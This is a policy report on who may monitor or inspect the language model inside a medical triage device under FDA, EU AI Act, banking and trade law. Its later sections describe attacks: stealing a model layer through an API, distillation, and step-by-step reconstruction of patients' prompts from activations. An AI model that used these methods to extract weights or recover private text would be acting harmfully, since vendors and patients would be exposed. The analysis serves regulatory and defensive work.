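Because nobody can test every sentence a nurse might type, the FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the manufacturer monitors it more closely afterward. Of the paper's ideas, this one could create the most demand for activation monitoring.

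Innolitics has strongly supported lighter premarket review in exchange for monitoring after sale since 2024, and it sells services to companies that would benefit from the change. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of a model in one population, months before launch, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Lenz is more skeptical. An earlier FDA guidance document already allowed data collected after sale to fill some gaps in premarket evidence, but in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this.

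The value of the exchange depends on whether monitoring finds errors. The FDA mentions rerunning the benchmarks periodically, having independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watching for declining performance. In the earlier example, 2 percent of consultations contained a dangerous error, so clinicians who reviewed 100 consultations at random would find about two errors. If they reviewed 100 that the better monitor had flagged, they would find about 25, compared with about 21 for the weaker monitor.

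Directing reviewers to suspicious cases therefore matters far more than the choice of monitor, and a text-only checker might do it nearly as well as a probe. The manufacturer would still need a random sample of cases to estimate the overall error rate.

The FDA also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring, and recognizes that these agents would need evaluation too. An activation probe might qualify, and so would a separate language model that reads each suggestion, which the manufacturer could set up without the vendor.

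### When the vendor changes the model

An update to a model can reach every product built on that model overnight. The FDA asks how manufacturers should detect and evaluate such changes, and Covington lists contracts and technical controls among the possible mechanisms. Arnold & Porter describe possible responses to a change, ranging from recording it in the manufacturer's quality system to obtaining FDA authorization before putting it into use.

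Prior authorization would work only if the old version stayed available during the review. If the vendor retired it first, the manufacturer would have to switch to a model the FDA had not considered or withdraw the assistant. Innolitics therefore advises manufacturers to negotiate notice of changes and "version pinning", which keeps a product on one version of the model.

In 2024, Innolitics asked the FDA whether rerunning a performance test every night would be enough to catch an unannounced change. Such a test would detect large changes more easily than small ones. With 500 new cases a night and an error rate of 2 percent, the manufacturer would expect 10 errors, with chance variation of about 3 in either direction. A rise to 3 percent would add only 5 errors, which could easily be due to chance. Reusing the same 500 cases each night would reduce this variation but leave other situations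 untested.

Internal signals could help detect model changes even if they were no better at finding wrong answers. Chauvin and colleagues detected likely changes by tracking token probabilities, which can shift before any visible answer does. Activations might be at least as sensitive. But regulators could also require a vendor to tell its customers when it changes the model, which would take much less work than providing a monitoring hook.

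### A confidential file on the foundation model

The FDA's proposal for obtaining information from vendors builds on an existing program, in which a supplier can submit a device master file to the agency and let device manufacturers refer to it in their own submissions. FDA staff read the file, but the manufacturers don't have to see it. A lawyer quoted in Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026) compares the idea with how the FDA handles gel capsules. The capsule maker may not want to share its recipe, but the FDA needs it to assess a drug sold in that capsule.

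For the triage assistant, the vendor would submit one file about its model and give the manufacturer permission to cite it. According to Innolitics and Hall Render, the proposed contents include:

- the model's architecture and where its training data came from
- supported uses, known limitations and ways the model fails in health care
- benchmark results, including results for different groups of patients
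- safety guardrails
- commitments to give notice of updates
- whether audit logs are available.

The file would not constitute approval of the model for any medical use. Many manufacturers could rely on one file, so the vendor would not have to answer the same questions repeatedly.

The vendor would not have to file. The FDA refers to vendors' "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Innolitics suggests that filing could become a selling point, since manufacturers may prefer a model that makes FDA review easier. This seems plausible for a vendor that wants medical customers, but less so for one that earns little from them.

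Even a complete file would serve a different purpose from activation monitoring, because it describes the model in general. The manufacturer would learn nothing new about the particular answer a nurse is reading. Audit logs come closest to recording individual answers, but a log of prompts and replies contains no activations. A vendor could use the file to show the FDA how it tested an activation monitor running on its own servers, without revealing the monitor's design to customers. The FDA could then judge the monitor.

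None of the five detailed accounts of the discussion paper, by Arnold & Porter, Covington, Hall Render, Innolitics and Lenz, reports any mention of activations, token probabilities or other signals from inside a running model. The 30-page paper may still mention such signals in passing, but all five firms are very unlikely to have overlooked a proposal to require access to them, because it would have been major news for their clients.

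### What hospitals, doctors and companies told the FDA

The comment period closed on October 19, 2026. The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). Commenters included patients, health care providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

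Groups representing health care providers want technology companies to answer for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices because, they say, the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). That argument is weaker when two companies made the product, because the device manufacturer knows how nurses use the triage assistant while the vendor knows the model. Holding only the manufacturer responsible gives it a reason to demand information from the vendor but doesn't let it compel the vendor to provide that information.

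ATA Action, the advocacy arm of the American Telemedicine Association, also calls for manufacturer accountability and supports the risk grid and change control plans. *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the group wants the FDA to compare a device with the care patients would realistically get without it. In some rural areas, that could mean a wait of months or no care at all. The same comparison would apply to an access rule. If the rule led a vendor to stop serving medical customers, some patients might lose a useful if imperfect tool.

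The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's members include both device manufacturers and foundation model providers. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the risk grid as a guide to evidence but opposes making it a new classification system. The Chamber warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design around them. It also prefers tests of specific tasks to broad claims of "competency" and wants requirements to rise gradually with risk. A rule that required activation access above some line on the grid would create the kind of boundary the Chamber objects to.

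These positions don't show whether the major vendors would submit a master file or what they would put in it. A group can hold manufacturers responsible and still oppose requiring vendors to disclose information. The Chamber represents both manufacturers and vendors, so its letter is a poor guide to what either would accept.

Earlier FDA consultations give some indication of where each side would stand. When the agency asked how to monitor AI devices in real use, patients wanted stronger reporting after sale, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the monitoring, and device companies favored existing rules, MedTech Dive reported. Olympus, which makes endoscopy equipment, wanted the FDA to use existing quality systems rather than create parallel ones (RAPS, *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*). In a letter on generative AI, the Consumer Technology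 Association asked the FDA to consider existing oversight first and avoid overly restrictive requirements (CTA). The American College of Radiology wanted the FDA to update its pathways, while the device lobby AdvaMed considered the agency's powers sufficient (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

### Whether the FDA has cleared a language-model device

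Sources conflict on whether any device built on a language model has passed FDA review. Innolitics reports that the agency cleared one, UpDoc, through the 510(k) pathway on December 23, 2025 (K253281). This report is more credible than a general statement that no such device is in regulated use, because it gives a specific date and clearance number.

The clearance was narrow. According to Innolitics, UpDoc's language model talks to the patient, a deterministic protocol governs the clinical part, and clinicians supervise. So the statement that no device exists may still hold for products whose model makes the medical decision, such as the triage assistant. A probe could also add less to UpDoc, because ordinary software tests can check the protocol, though it might help detect that the model had misunderstood a patient.

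### Device rules in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 also makes the manufacturer responsible for the finished device. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment falls into Class IIa or higher, and into Class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. The triage assistant could well be in Class III. Before sale, a notified body (an independent organization designated by a national authority) would assess its technical documentation and the manufacturer's quality system. The manufacturer must also run a post-market surveillance system and report serious incidents.

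Notified bodies can, where appropriate, audit the premises of a manufacturer's suppliers, which may include the vendor of a rented model. The FDA's quality regulation does not extend to vendors in this way. Such an audit would normally examine procedures and records, and the EU's medical device regulation does not mention activations. As adopted in 2017, the EU regulation also has no equivalent of the FDA's change control plans, which makes frequent vendor updates harder to accommodate. The EU's AI Act imposes separate duties on AI systems and general-purpose models.

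### Oversight by reviewing outputs alone

A regulator could also rely entirely on people checking outputs. Suppose a state let an AI system prescribe acne creams from a short list without a doctor's visit. A physician might approve every prescription for the first 100 patients and check a weekly sample after that.

If 2 percent of prescriptions were wrong, a physician checking the first 100 would expect to find two, and would have a 13 percent chance of finding none. That may be tolerable for acne creams, where most mistakes do little lasting damage and a short list of options rules out the worst ones. Emergency triage can't be limited to harmless options, and a doctor who reviews a sample at the end of the week would be too late to help a patient sent home with a heart attack.

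## Which regulators can already inspect a model's internals, and can vendors refuse?

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to the internals of a general-purpose AI model, and its rules describe that access broadly enough to include activations. Medical device regulators have narrower powers over the model inside a product, and most of those powers will have little effect until 2027 or 2028. None of these powers gives a hospital or device manufacturer a continuous feed of activations. Vendors can seldom refuse a lawful demand on trade-secret grounds, but they can insist that the regulator keep the secrets confidential. In the United States, they may also be able to claim compensation if the government publishes them.

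### When the EU's high-risk rules start

The EU's AI Act has one set of duties for high-risk AI systems and another for general-purpose models. The triage assistant would be a high-risk system both because it is a medical device that a notified body has to assess and because Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes the triage of emergency patients.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Annex III list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The legislators blamed the delay on late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. It is unclear which date applies to a system that falls into both groups. Under the omnibus, such a system goes through the device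 assessment procedure, so the 2028 date may apply, but a cautious manufacturer would prepare for 2027.

A product already on sale by the start date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterward. Replacing the underlying model might count as such a change, which would bring an older assistant under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

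Medical devices could still be exempted from part of the Act. The omnibus lets the Commission limit many of the high-risk duties where product law already gives equal protection, and the Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. The Commission's December 2025 proposal to simplify the EU's medical device rules would go further, moving these devices to a part of the Act's product list where most of the duties do not apply directly. The omnibus made that move for machinery but not for medical devices.

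### Logs and monitoring after sale

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, reproduced by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks or substantial modifications, support post-market monitoring, and let the organization using the system oversee it. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, the Act lists the minimum contents of the logs, including the start and end of each use and the input that produced a match, but it has no such list for medical systems.

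A log of the prompts, suggestions, model versions and any monitor's scores would probably satisfy this duty for the triage assistant. Activations don't fit the word "events" well. At the 1.3 gigabytes per exchange estimated earlier, recording them for 10,000 consultations would take 13 terabytes of storage. A court would probably expect clearer wording before requiring that.

Article 72 requires the manufacturer to actively collect and analyze data on how the system performs after sale, throughout its lifetime (the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the text in *Article 72 Post-Market Monitoring by Providers*). The data may come from hospitals or other sources. A manufacturer could meet this duty by having clinicians review a sample of suggestions, running a text-only checker or using a probe.

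The Commission was supposed to impose a template for monitoring plans. The omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The Commission could use the guidance to recommend activation monitoring for some products, but not to require it.

### What a device authority can obtain

Several provisions give someone a right to look further into a high-risk system or the model behind it:

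| Who can ask | Whom they ask | What they can obtain | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Model vendor | Access suited to the evaluation, possibly including weights and "system state" | August 2026 |
| Device authority | Device manufacturer | Documentation and data sets; source code as a last resort | 2027 or 2028 |
| Device authority, through the EU's AI Office | Model vendor | Information about the model that bears on a suspected breach | 2027 or 2028 |
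| Notified body | Device manufacturer | The trained model and its parameters, as a last resort | 2027 or 2028 |
| Device manufacturer | Model vendor | Technical access that the two settle in a written agreement | 2027 or 2028 |

The national authorities that police medical devices will normally also enforce the AI Act for those devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, they can obtain full access to a system's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data, where their task requires it. They can get the source code only if they need it to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after tests based on the documentation and data have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

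Source code is the text that programmers write. Activations exist only while a model is running, so a power to obtain source code does not naturally include them. For the triage assistant, that power might not even reach the model, because the model stays on the vendor's servers. The manufacturer's code would contain its instructions to the model and the call to the vendor's API.

The EU's 2019 general regulation on market surveillance allows authorities to demand technical information about a product, including access to embedded software where they need it to assess compliance. That power could extend to a model installed inside a device, but it is much harder to argue that it covers a model the device calls over the internet.

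Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body may obtain "the training and trained models of the AI system, including its relevant parameters" once all other reasonable means have failed. Article 43 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, extends this power to medical devices. A notified body could compute the activations itself with the weights and a set of test cases. This wording also weakens any claim that "source code" in Article 74 implicitly includes weights, since the legislators named models and parameters where they wanted them covered. But the power applies before sale and is subject to trade-secret law, and a manufacturer that rents a model has no parameters to hand over.

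A device authority that cannot proceed for this reason can turn to the AI Office, the Commission department that oversees general-purpose models. Under the procedure on the European Commission's *Article 75* page, the authority must first make all appropriate efforts to get the information, and the AI Office then enforces access and passes on whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. If the vendor had stored the activations from a disputed suggestion, or could recompute them, the authority might obtain them this way. The procedure is designed to determine whether one product breaks the rules, so it would not support monitoring of every answer.

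The AI Office has stronger powers over products whose maker also built the underlying model. It can order companies to give it access to these products and to retain data, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*. But Article 75 excludes medical devices from these powers, even when the company that built the model also sells the device.

### What the vendor owes the manufacturer

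The Act's rules on suppliers offer its best route to continuous monitoring. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the provider of a high-risk system (here the device manufacturer) and anyone who supplies an AI model for it must make a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, "technical access" and other assistance the manufacturer needs to comply fully with the Act. The July amendment added AI models by name to the list of supplies covered, though *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, had interpreted the earlier wording as covering them. The omnibus also made breaches of this duty punishable by fines.

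A monitoring hook is a form of technical access, so the two companies could include one in their agreement. The vendor's obligation to offer it depends on whether the manufacturer needs it. The vendor could argue that it doesn't, because a trained text-only checker detects nearly as many errors, and the studies compared earlier would support this. The manufacturer would have a stronger case if it could show that, for its own patients, a probe caught dangerous errors the text checker missed.

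The duty also takes the form of an agreement between two companies, one of which may be far larger than the other. The AI Office may publish template contract terms, but using them would be voluntary. A vendor can always refuse to sell to medical customers. A separate duty requires the maker of a finished AI system to give "targeted technical access" to a company that turns the system into a high-risk one. The maker can avoid this duty by clearly stating that its system is not for high-risk uses.

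### The Commission's power to evaluate models

The European Commission's own power applies to the vendor. According to its *Article 92* page, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model either to check whether the provider complies with the AI Act, when requested documents don't settle the matter, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level. It can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

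Detailed rules followed eight days later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. These rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), list the kinds of access the Commission may request, including access to the model's weights, to the infrastructure that hosts it, and "to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". The Commission may ask for every level of access that the vendor's own employees have. It may also require the vendor to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do.

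The regulation does not define "system state". In computing, a program's state is the data it holds at a given moment, which for a model that is answering includes its activations. The power to modify the state would also cover steering experiments like those in the triage study. A vendor could argue that Article 92 never mentions internal states and that the Commission has gone beyond it. This argument seems weak because "further appropriate technical means" is broad and evaluators with the weights could compute the activations anyway.

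The vendor can more easily dispute whether a particular request is justified. The access must suit the evaluation's purpose, and the request must state its legal basis and reasons. If the triage assistant missed several heart attacks at one group of hospitals, for example, that would be a serious matter for the device authority but hard to present as a systemic risk across the EU.

The implementing regulation provides for vendors to share information "in real or near real-time" through APIs, and the Commission has to define how and for how long. The Commission could therefore watch a live feed from a model during an evaluation, but a permanent feed of hospital consultations would go well beyond the two grounds in Article 92. The feed would also go to officials in Brussels, who could not warn the nurse.

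Vendors that refuse can be fined. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* puts the maximum fine at 3 percent of global annual turnover and ranks the AI Office's powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over leading AI models. The implementing regulation also allows the Commission to keep a model off the EU market during an investigation if the case is urgent, there is an apparent breach, and there is a risk of serious harm.

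### Banks and the models they buy

US bank supervisors have long expected banks to check the models they buy. In 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to obtain evidence from vendors on how a model was designed and tested. Banks then had to validate their own use of the model, monitor the results, and plan for when the vendor stopped supporting it.

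The same guidance accepted that a vendor might withhold its code. Banks were then expected to rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs and watching the outputs) and on comparison with other models, neither of which requires access to the model's internals. Banking is therefore a good precedent for holding a device manufacturer accountable for a model it rents, but it offers little support for giving the manufacturer access to activations.

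The precedent has also weakened for language models. In April 2026, the federal bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with a revised version that excludes generative AI and AI agents. Separate 2023 guidance on outside suppliers still applies and encourages banks to negotiate audit rights. Neither document has the force of law.

Two statutes come closer to an access rule. The US Bank Service Company Act allows regulators to examine certain services that an outside company performs for a bank as if the bank performed them itself. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires contracts with technology suppliers that support a bank's critical functions to give both the bank and its supervisor rights of access, inspection and audit. With a similar law for medical devices, a small manufacturer would not have to negotiate for those rights. Article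 74 of the EU's AI Act also puts existing financial authorities in charge of high-risk AI in the institutions they regulate.

Both statutes provide for inspection but not for monitoring of each decision. Banks need such monitoring less than hospitals do, because a lender eventually learns which borrowers defaulted and can usually absorb the loss on one bad loan while it improves the model. A hospital may never learn that a triage suggestion was wrong, and the patient bears the harm.

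### Recorders in cars

Under a 2019 EU safety regulation, car makers must fit an event data recorder in every new car sold since July 2024. The recorder stores speed, braking and similar data from just before, during and just after a crash. Authorities can retrieve the data through a standard interface for accident research, and the data must not identify the car or its owner.

The United States does not require new cars to have data recorders. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration proposed such a requirement in 2012 and withdrew it in 2019, by which time nearly all new cars had recorders. When a manufacturer chooses to install one, the agency requires it to capture certain data in a set format, and the manufacturer must make sure that a tool for reading it is on the market. Under a 2015 federal law, the data belongs to the car's owner or lessee.

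This is a better precedent for a monitoring hook than anything in banking. Legislators required companies to design a product that others could examine later, and they limited who may read the data and for what purpose. American experience suggests that standards can be useful even when installation is voluntary.

Unlike speed and braking, which mean the same thing in every car, activations have no common meaning across models. A regulator could standardize the hook and the format of a monitor's scores, but not what each activation represents. A crash also triggers the recorder to save the few seconds around it. There is no such trigger when the assistant labels jaw pain "routine", and the hospital may discover the mistake hours later. The closest equivalent would be to keep what the vendor needs to recompute the activations for the few consultations that matter. Investigators use recorders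 after an accident, so recorders are a weak precedent for live monitoring.

### Trade secrets and confidentiality

A vendor could plausibly claim activations as trade secrets. In the EU and the United States, information qualifies if it is secret, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A large collection of activations has commercial value because it might help a competitor copy the model. The claim is weaker for a single monitor's score.

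Even a valid trade secret claim does not generally block a regulator. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive leaves in place laws that require companies to disclose information to public authorities, and treats such disclosure as lawful. The AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and notified bodies to protect the trade secrets they receive, including source code (Article 78, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute). *High-risk AI transparency?* (2025), an article on the Act's oversight bodies, likewise describes their powers as legal mandates for access under a duty of confidentiality.

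*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) treats secrecy as a conditional limit that an authority has to apply. It draws on *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, a 2025 decision of the EU's Court of Justice. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. When the customer asked for an explanation, the credit company cited trade secrets. The court held that the credit company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the two sides' interests. The case concerned data protection law, but the same approach would suit a dispute over activations, since a company cannot settle the question by calling something secret.

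Vendors may still obstruct transparency by labeling basic functions as proprietary, according to a post on the Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2025). The implementing regulation partly addresses this in proceedings that could lead to a fine. The Commission can require a company to justify each confidentiality claim, document by document, and to supply a version with the secrets removed. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. It may also disclose a real secret if there is an overriding interest, after giving the company at least a week to object.

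Secrecy matters more when the manufacturer asks for access, because a private company has no official duty of confidentiality. Article 25 expressly protects trade secrets in some supplier relationships but does not mention the written agreements between a manufacturer and its model supplier. That omission is weak evidence that trade secrets are unprotected there, because a recital to the original Act, which guides interpretation, states that suppliers should cooperate without compromising their trade secrets. A vendor could therefore probably insist on releasing only scores, or on strict contract terms.

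American law reaches a similar result for regulators. The federal trade secrets statute does not prohibit lawful government activity, so it gives a vendor no defense against a valid demand. Another statute makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority, and the Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets from release. Both laws protect the information after the regulator has it. The regulator still needs a statute that authorizes the demand, and the FDA may not have one that covers model vendors.

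### The takings question in the United States

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property under this rule. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to register its pesticides. Congress then allowed the agency to use such data when considering competitors' applications and to release some of it to the public.

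The result depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted each set of data:

- Before October 1972, the law gave no firm guarantee of confidentiality, so there was no taking.
- From then until the end of September 1978, it protected data that a company had marked as trade secrets, so using or releasing that data could be a taking.
- After that, Monsanto knew that the agency might use and release the data, and it chose to register its products anyway, so there was again no taking.

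Even for the middle period, the court would not stop the program. Monsanto's remedy was to claim compensation.

Courts would probably uphold an access rule that announced its terms in advance and kept activations with the regulator. The legal risk would be greater if the regulator published the activations, or passed them to competitors after promising secrecy. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to give the state their ingredient lists, because the state could publish the lists and destroy their value.

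The vendor's best argument is that it never accepted the bargain Monsanto did. The FDA authorizes the manufacturer to sell the triage assistant, but the vendor needs no permission to offer its model. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat the right to sell raisins as a special government benefit that could justify taking part of the crop. A vendor could argue the same about selling access to a language model. The government could reply that nobody has to serve medical customers. That reply would be stronger if the rule applied only to models that vendors knowingly supply for regulated devices.

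Requiring a vendor to run an outsider's monitor on its servers could raise a different claim. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a California rule letting union organizers onto farms was a taking. The Court also said that reasonable health and safety inspections required for a license or permit are generally not takings. No court appears to have applied this reasoning to a probe, and a vendor that wrote and ran its own monitor would have a weaker claim. Takings law would probably not block access in either case, but it could make careless disclosure expensive.

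### Limits in trade agreements

Several trade agreements restrict government demands for source code. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), in force since 2020, has one of the broadest clauses. The clause bars a government from requiring a company from another member country to hand over source code, or an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition of selling its software. In the agreement, "algorithm" means a defined sequence of steps for solving a problem or obtaining a result.

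Activations are the numbers such steps produce, so a demand for activations alone would probably not break the rule. A demand for weights is harder to classify, because weights are not code but do determine what the model computes. Requiring only a monitor's scores would raise the least doubt.

The USMCA also has an exception that lets regulators require a company to preserve source code or an algorithm and make it available for a specific investigation, inspection, examination or enforcement action, provided the regulators guard against unauthorized disclosure. This exception fits an inquiry into missed heart attacks well but is less suited to a standing condition on every sale. A government that wanted continuous access to code or weights would therefore need to rely on the agreement's general exceptions, which include measures necessary to protect health.

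Other agreements are narrower or have different exceptions. The CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement, covers source code but not algorithms, and only in mass-market software. The EU's agreement with the United Kingdom lets governments invoke its general exceptions for certification procedures. The EU has no comparable treaty with the United States, so an American vendor could not use such a clause to resist a request under Article 92.

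These clauses also protect only foreign companies, so an American vendor could not cite the USMCA against the FDA. A Canadian vendor might have a complaint, but it would have to persuade its government to take up the case, because these disputes are normally between governments. The FDA's demand would stand in the meantime.

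## What security and privacy risks would activation access create?

Exporting raw activations is risky because outsiders can often use them to reconstruct the text that a user, such as a nurse, typed, and a rival could use them to help train an imitation of the model. Exporting only a single risk score per answer exposes far less, but some risk remains because any monitoring adds some software close to the model's weights.

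### Recovering part of a model through its API

Even an ordinary API can expose part of a model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer, which computes the logits, of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. Babbage calculates tens of thousands of logits from only 2,048 activations, so the logits can vary in only 2,048 independent ways. Over many answers, that pattern reveals the model's width and, up to a mathematical transformation, the layer's weights. The researchers did not extract the same layer from GPT-3.5 Turbo, but estimated that doing so for one version would cost about $2,000.

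The attack did little direct harm. OpenAI had given permission, and the researchers deleted the data. They saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond one layer and no immediate practical consequences of knowing that layer. OpenAI and Google still changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive, so vendors have a security reason as well as a commercial one to restrict access to token probabilities.

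Raw activations would probably make this kind of extraction easier, because an outsider could see the numbers that enter and leave each layer. It is unclear how much of a leading model anyone could recover this way.

### Imitating a model from its answers

A rival can also imitate a model without recovering any of its weights, through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges. In June 2026, Anthropic told two US senators that people linked to Alibaba had generated another 28.8 million exchanges in just over six weeks, according to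 a Taiwanese news report, 蕃新聞's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026).

In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) made a broader accusation, alleging that six named companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The alleged campaigns relied on the models' ordinary text outputs, so refusing activation access would not prevent imitation. Granting it, however, could make imitation more effective.

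Activations could help a rival copy a model. Developers have long trained small models to match a larger model's activations as well as its answers, and a rival could do the same. No public study appears to have measured how much this would help in copying a leading commercial model.

Activations could also expose reasoning that vendors now hide. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new defenses have cut the data imitators collect by about 90 to 99 percent. The defenses include restricting access to Claude's reasoning, the text it writes before its answer, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Because reasoning tokens pass through the same layers as other text, someone with their activations might be able to reconstruct the reasoning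 using the methods that work on prompts.

A single hospital would also generate far fewer exchanges than the alleged Alibaba campaign. At 300 triage cases a day, it would generate about 110,000 a year, so about 260 such hospitals would need a year to match the campaign, and all their exchanges would be about triage. The greater danger is a rival that poses as a manufacturer and chooses its own prompts. A vendor can reduce that risk by checking its customers and capping their requests. Device manufacturers should be easier to check than thousands of fake accounts because they have to identify themselves to a regulator.

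One of the agencies' recommended defenses could endanger patients. They advise AI companies to subtly alter the responses they send to suspected imitators. If a vendor mistook a busy hospital for an imitator, the nurse could receive altered triage advice. A manufacturer should ask for a contract that rules this out.

### Reconstructing a patient's words

Activations usually preserve the text that produced them. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, under standard conditions, two different prompts to a transformer, the design behind most language models, almost surely produce different activations at the last token. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts on real models and found no pair with the same activations.

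Nikolaou and colleagues then built a method for recovering the text. Someone with a model's weights and the activations for "woman, 58, jaw pain" at every token can try different first tokens until one reproduces the first set of activations, then keep that token and move on to the second. The search can proceed one token at a time because each set of activations depends only on the text up to that point. On two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the method found every token after trying less than 0.22 percent of the vocabulary on average.

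Three other studies used different methods: *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026), *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) and *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025). In the table, F1 measures how well the recovered tokens match the originals, from 0 to 100.

| Study | Model | What the attacker used | Text | Result |
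|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolaou and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | Weights | 100 prompts of 20 tokens | All recovered exactly |
| Słowikowski and Majewski | GPT-2 Small | Weights | 200 prompts of 10 tokens | 97.5 percent recovered exactly |
| Bell | GPT-2 Small | A decoder trained on texts and their activations | 500 texts of 32 tokens | 94 percent recovered exactly |
| Dong and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Weights | 25 long symptom descriptions | F1 of 96.7 |
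| Dong and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | A decoder trained on texts and their activations | 100 long mental-health prompts | F1 of 90.8; 2 percent recovered exactly |

GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, so the results from Dong and colleagues are more relevant to the triage assistant. They recovered one 4,112-token medical prompt with an F1 of 86.9. The mistakes would do little to protect a patient. In one mental-health prompt, the method changed "friend" to "boyfriend" but left most of an account of a family conflict intact. Słowikowski and Majewski found that common function words caused most of their method's failures, while it recovered content words almost perfectly. In a triage note, it would be more likely to recover "jaw" and "nausea" than "for" and "an".

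An attacker without the weights can still recover much of a prompt's text from its activations. For the last result in the table, Dong and colleagues trained a translation model on about 9,500 general-purpose prompts and their activations, none of them from the mental-health dataset. The same approach did much worse on programming questions, with an F1 of about 60, because those questions differed more from the training data. A manufacturer or auditor who could submit its own text and see the resulting activations could train such a decoder.

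Activations may expose medical images too. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) reconstructed pictures and text from the activations of two vision-language models in *Inverting the Hidden*. Their method roughly halved the image error of the best earlier attacks and recovered up to 99 percent of text tokens. The attacker needed the weights of the model's early layers. Anyone can download these for an open-weight model, but an outsider would not normally have them for a commercial one.

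### Choosing which activations to release

A vendor could release only activations from late layers, where Obeso and colleagues attached their probes. This can make prompts harder to reconstruct with some methods, but it doesn't reliably protect patients. In one test on a 32-layer Llama 2 model, Dong and colleagues recovered 53 percent of short prompts exactly from layer 2 but only 4 percent from the last layer. However, a method that Nikolaou and colleagues tested on GPT-2 worked at every depth and took only slightly longer on later layers.

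Releasing activations for only one token helps more. When Bell's decoder had only the last token's activations, it recovered none of the 32-token texts exactly and got 8 percent of the tokens right. But an attacker who has a list of possible texts can compare the activations with each one. For example, an employee with access to the hospital's notes might be able to work out which patient a supposedly anonymous record came from.

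Activations from the model's answer may also contain information from the patient's note, since every token's activations draw on the preceding text. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) reports a similar problem in recurrent models, which carry a summary of earlier text forward in memory. Private facts could still be inferred from that memory after the conversation had moved on to public topics.

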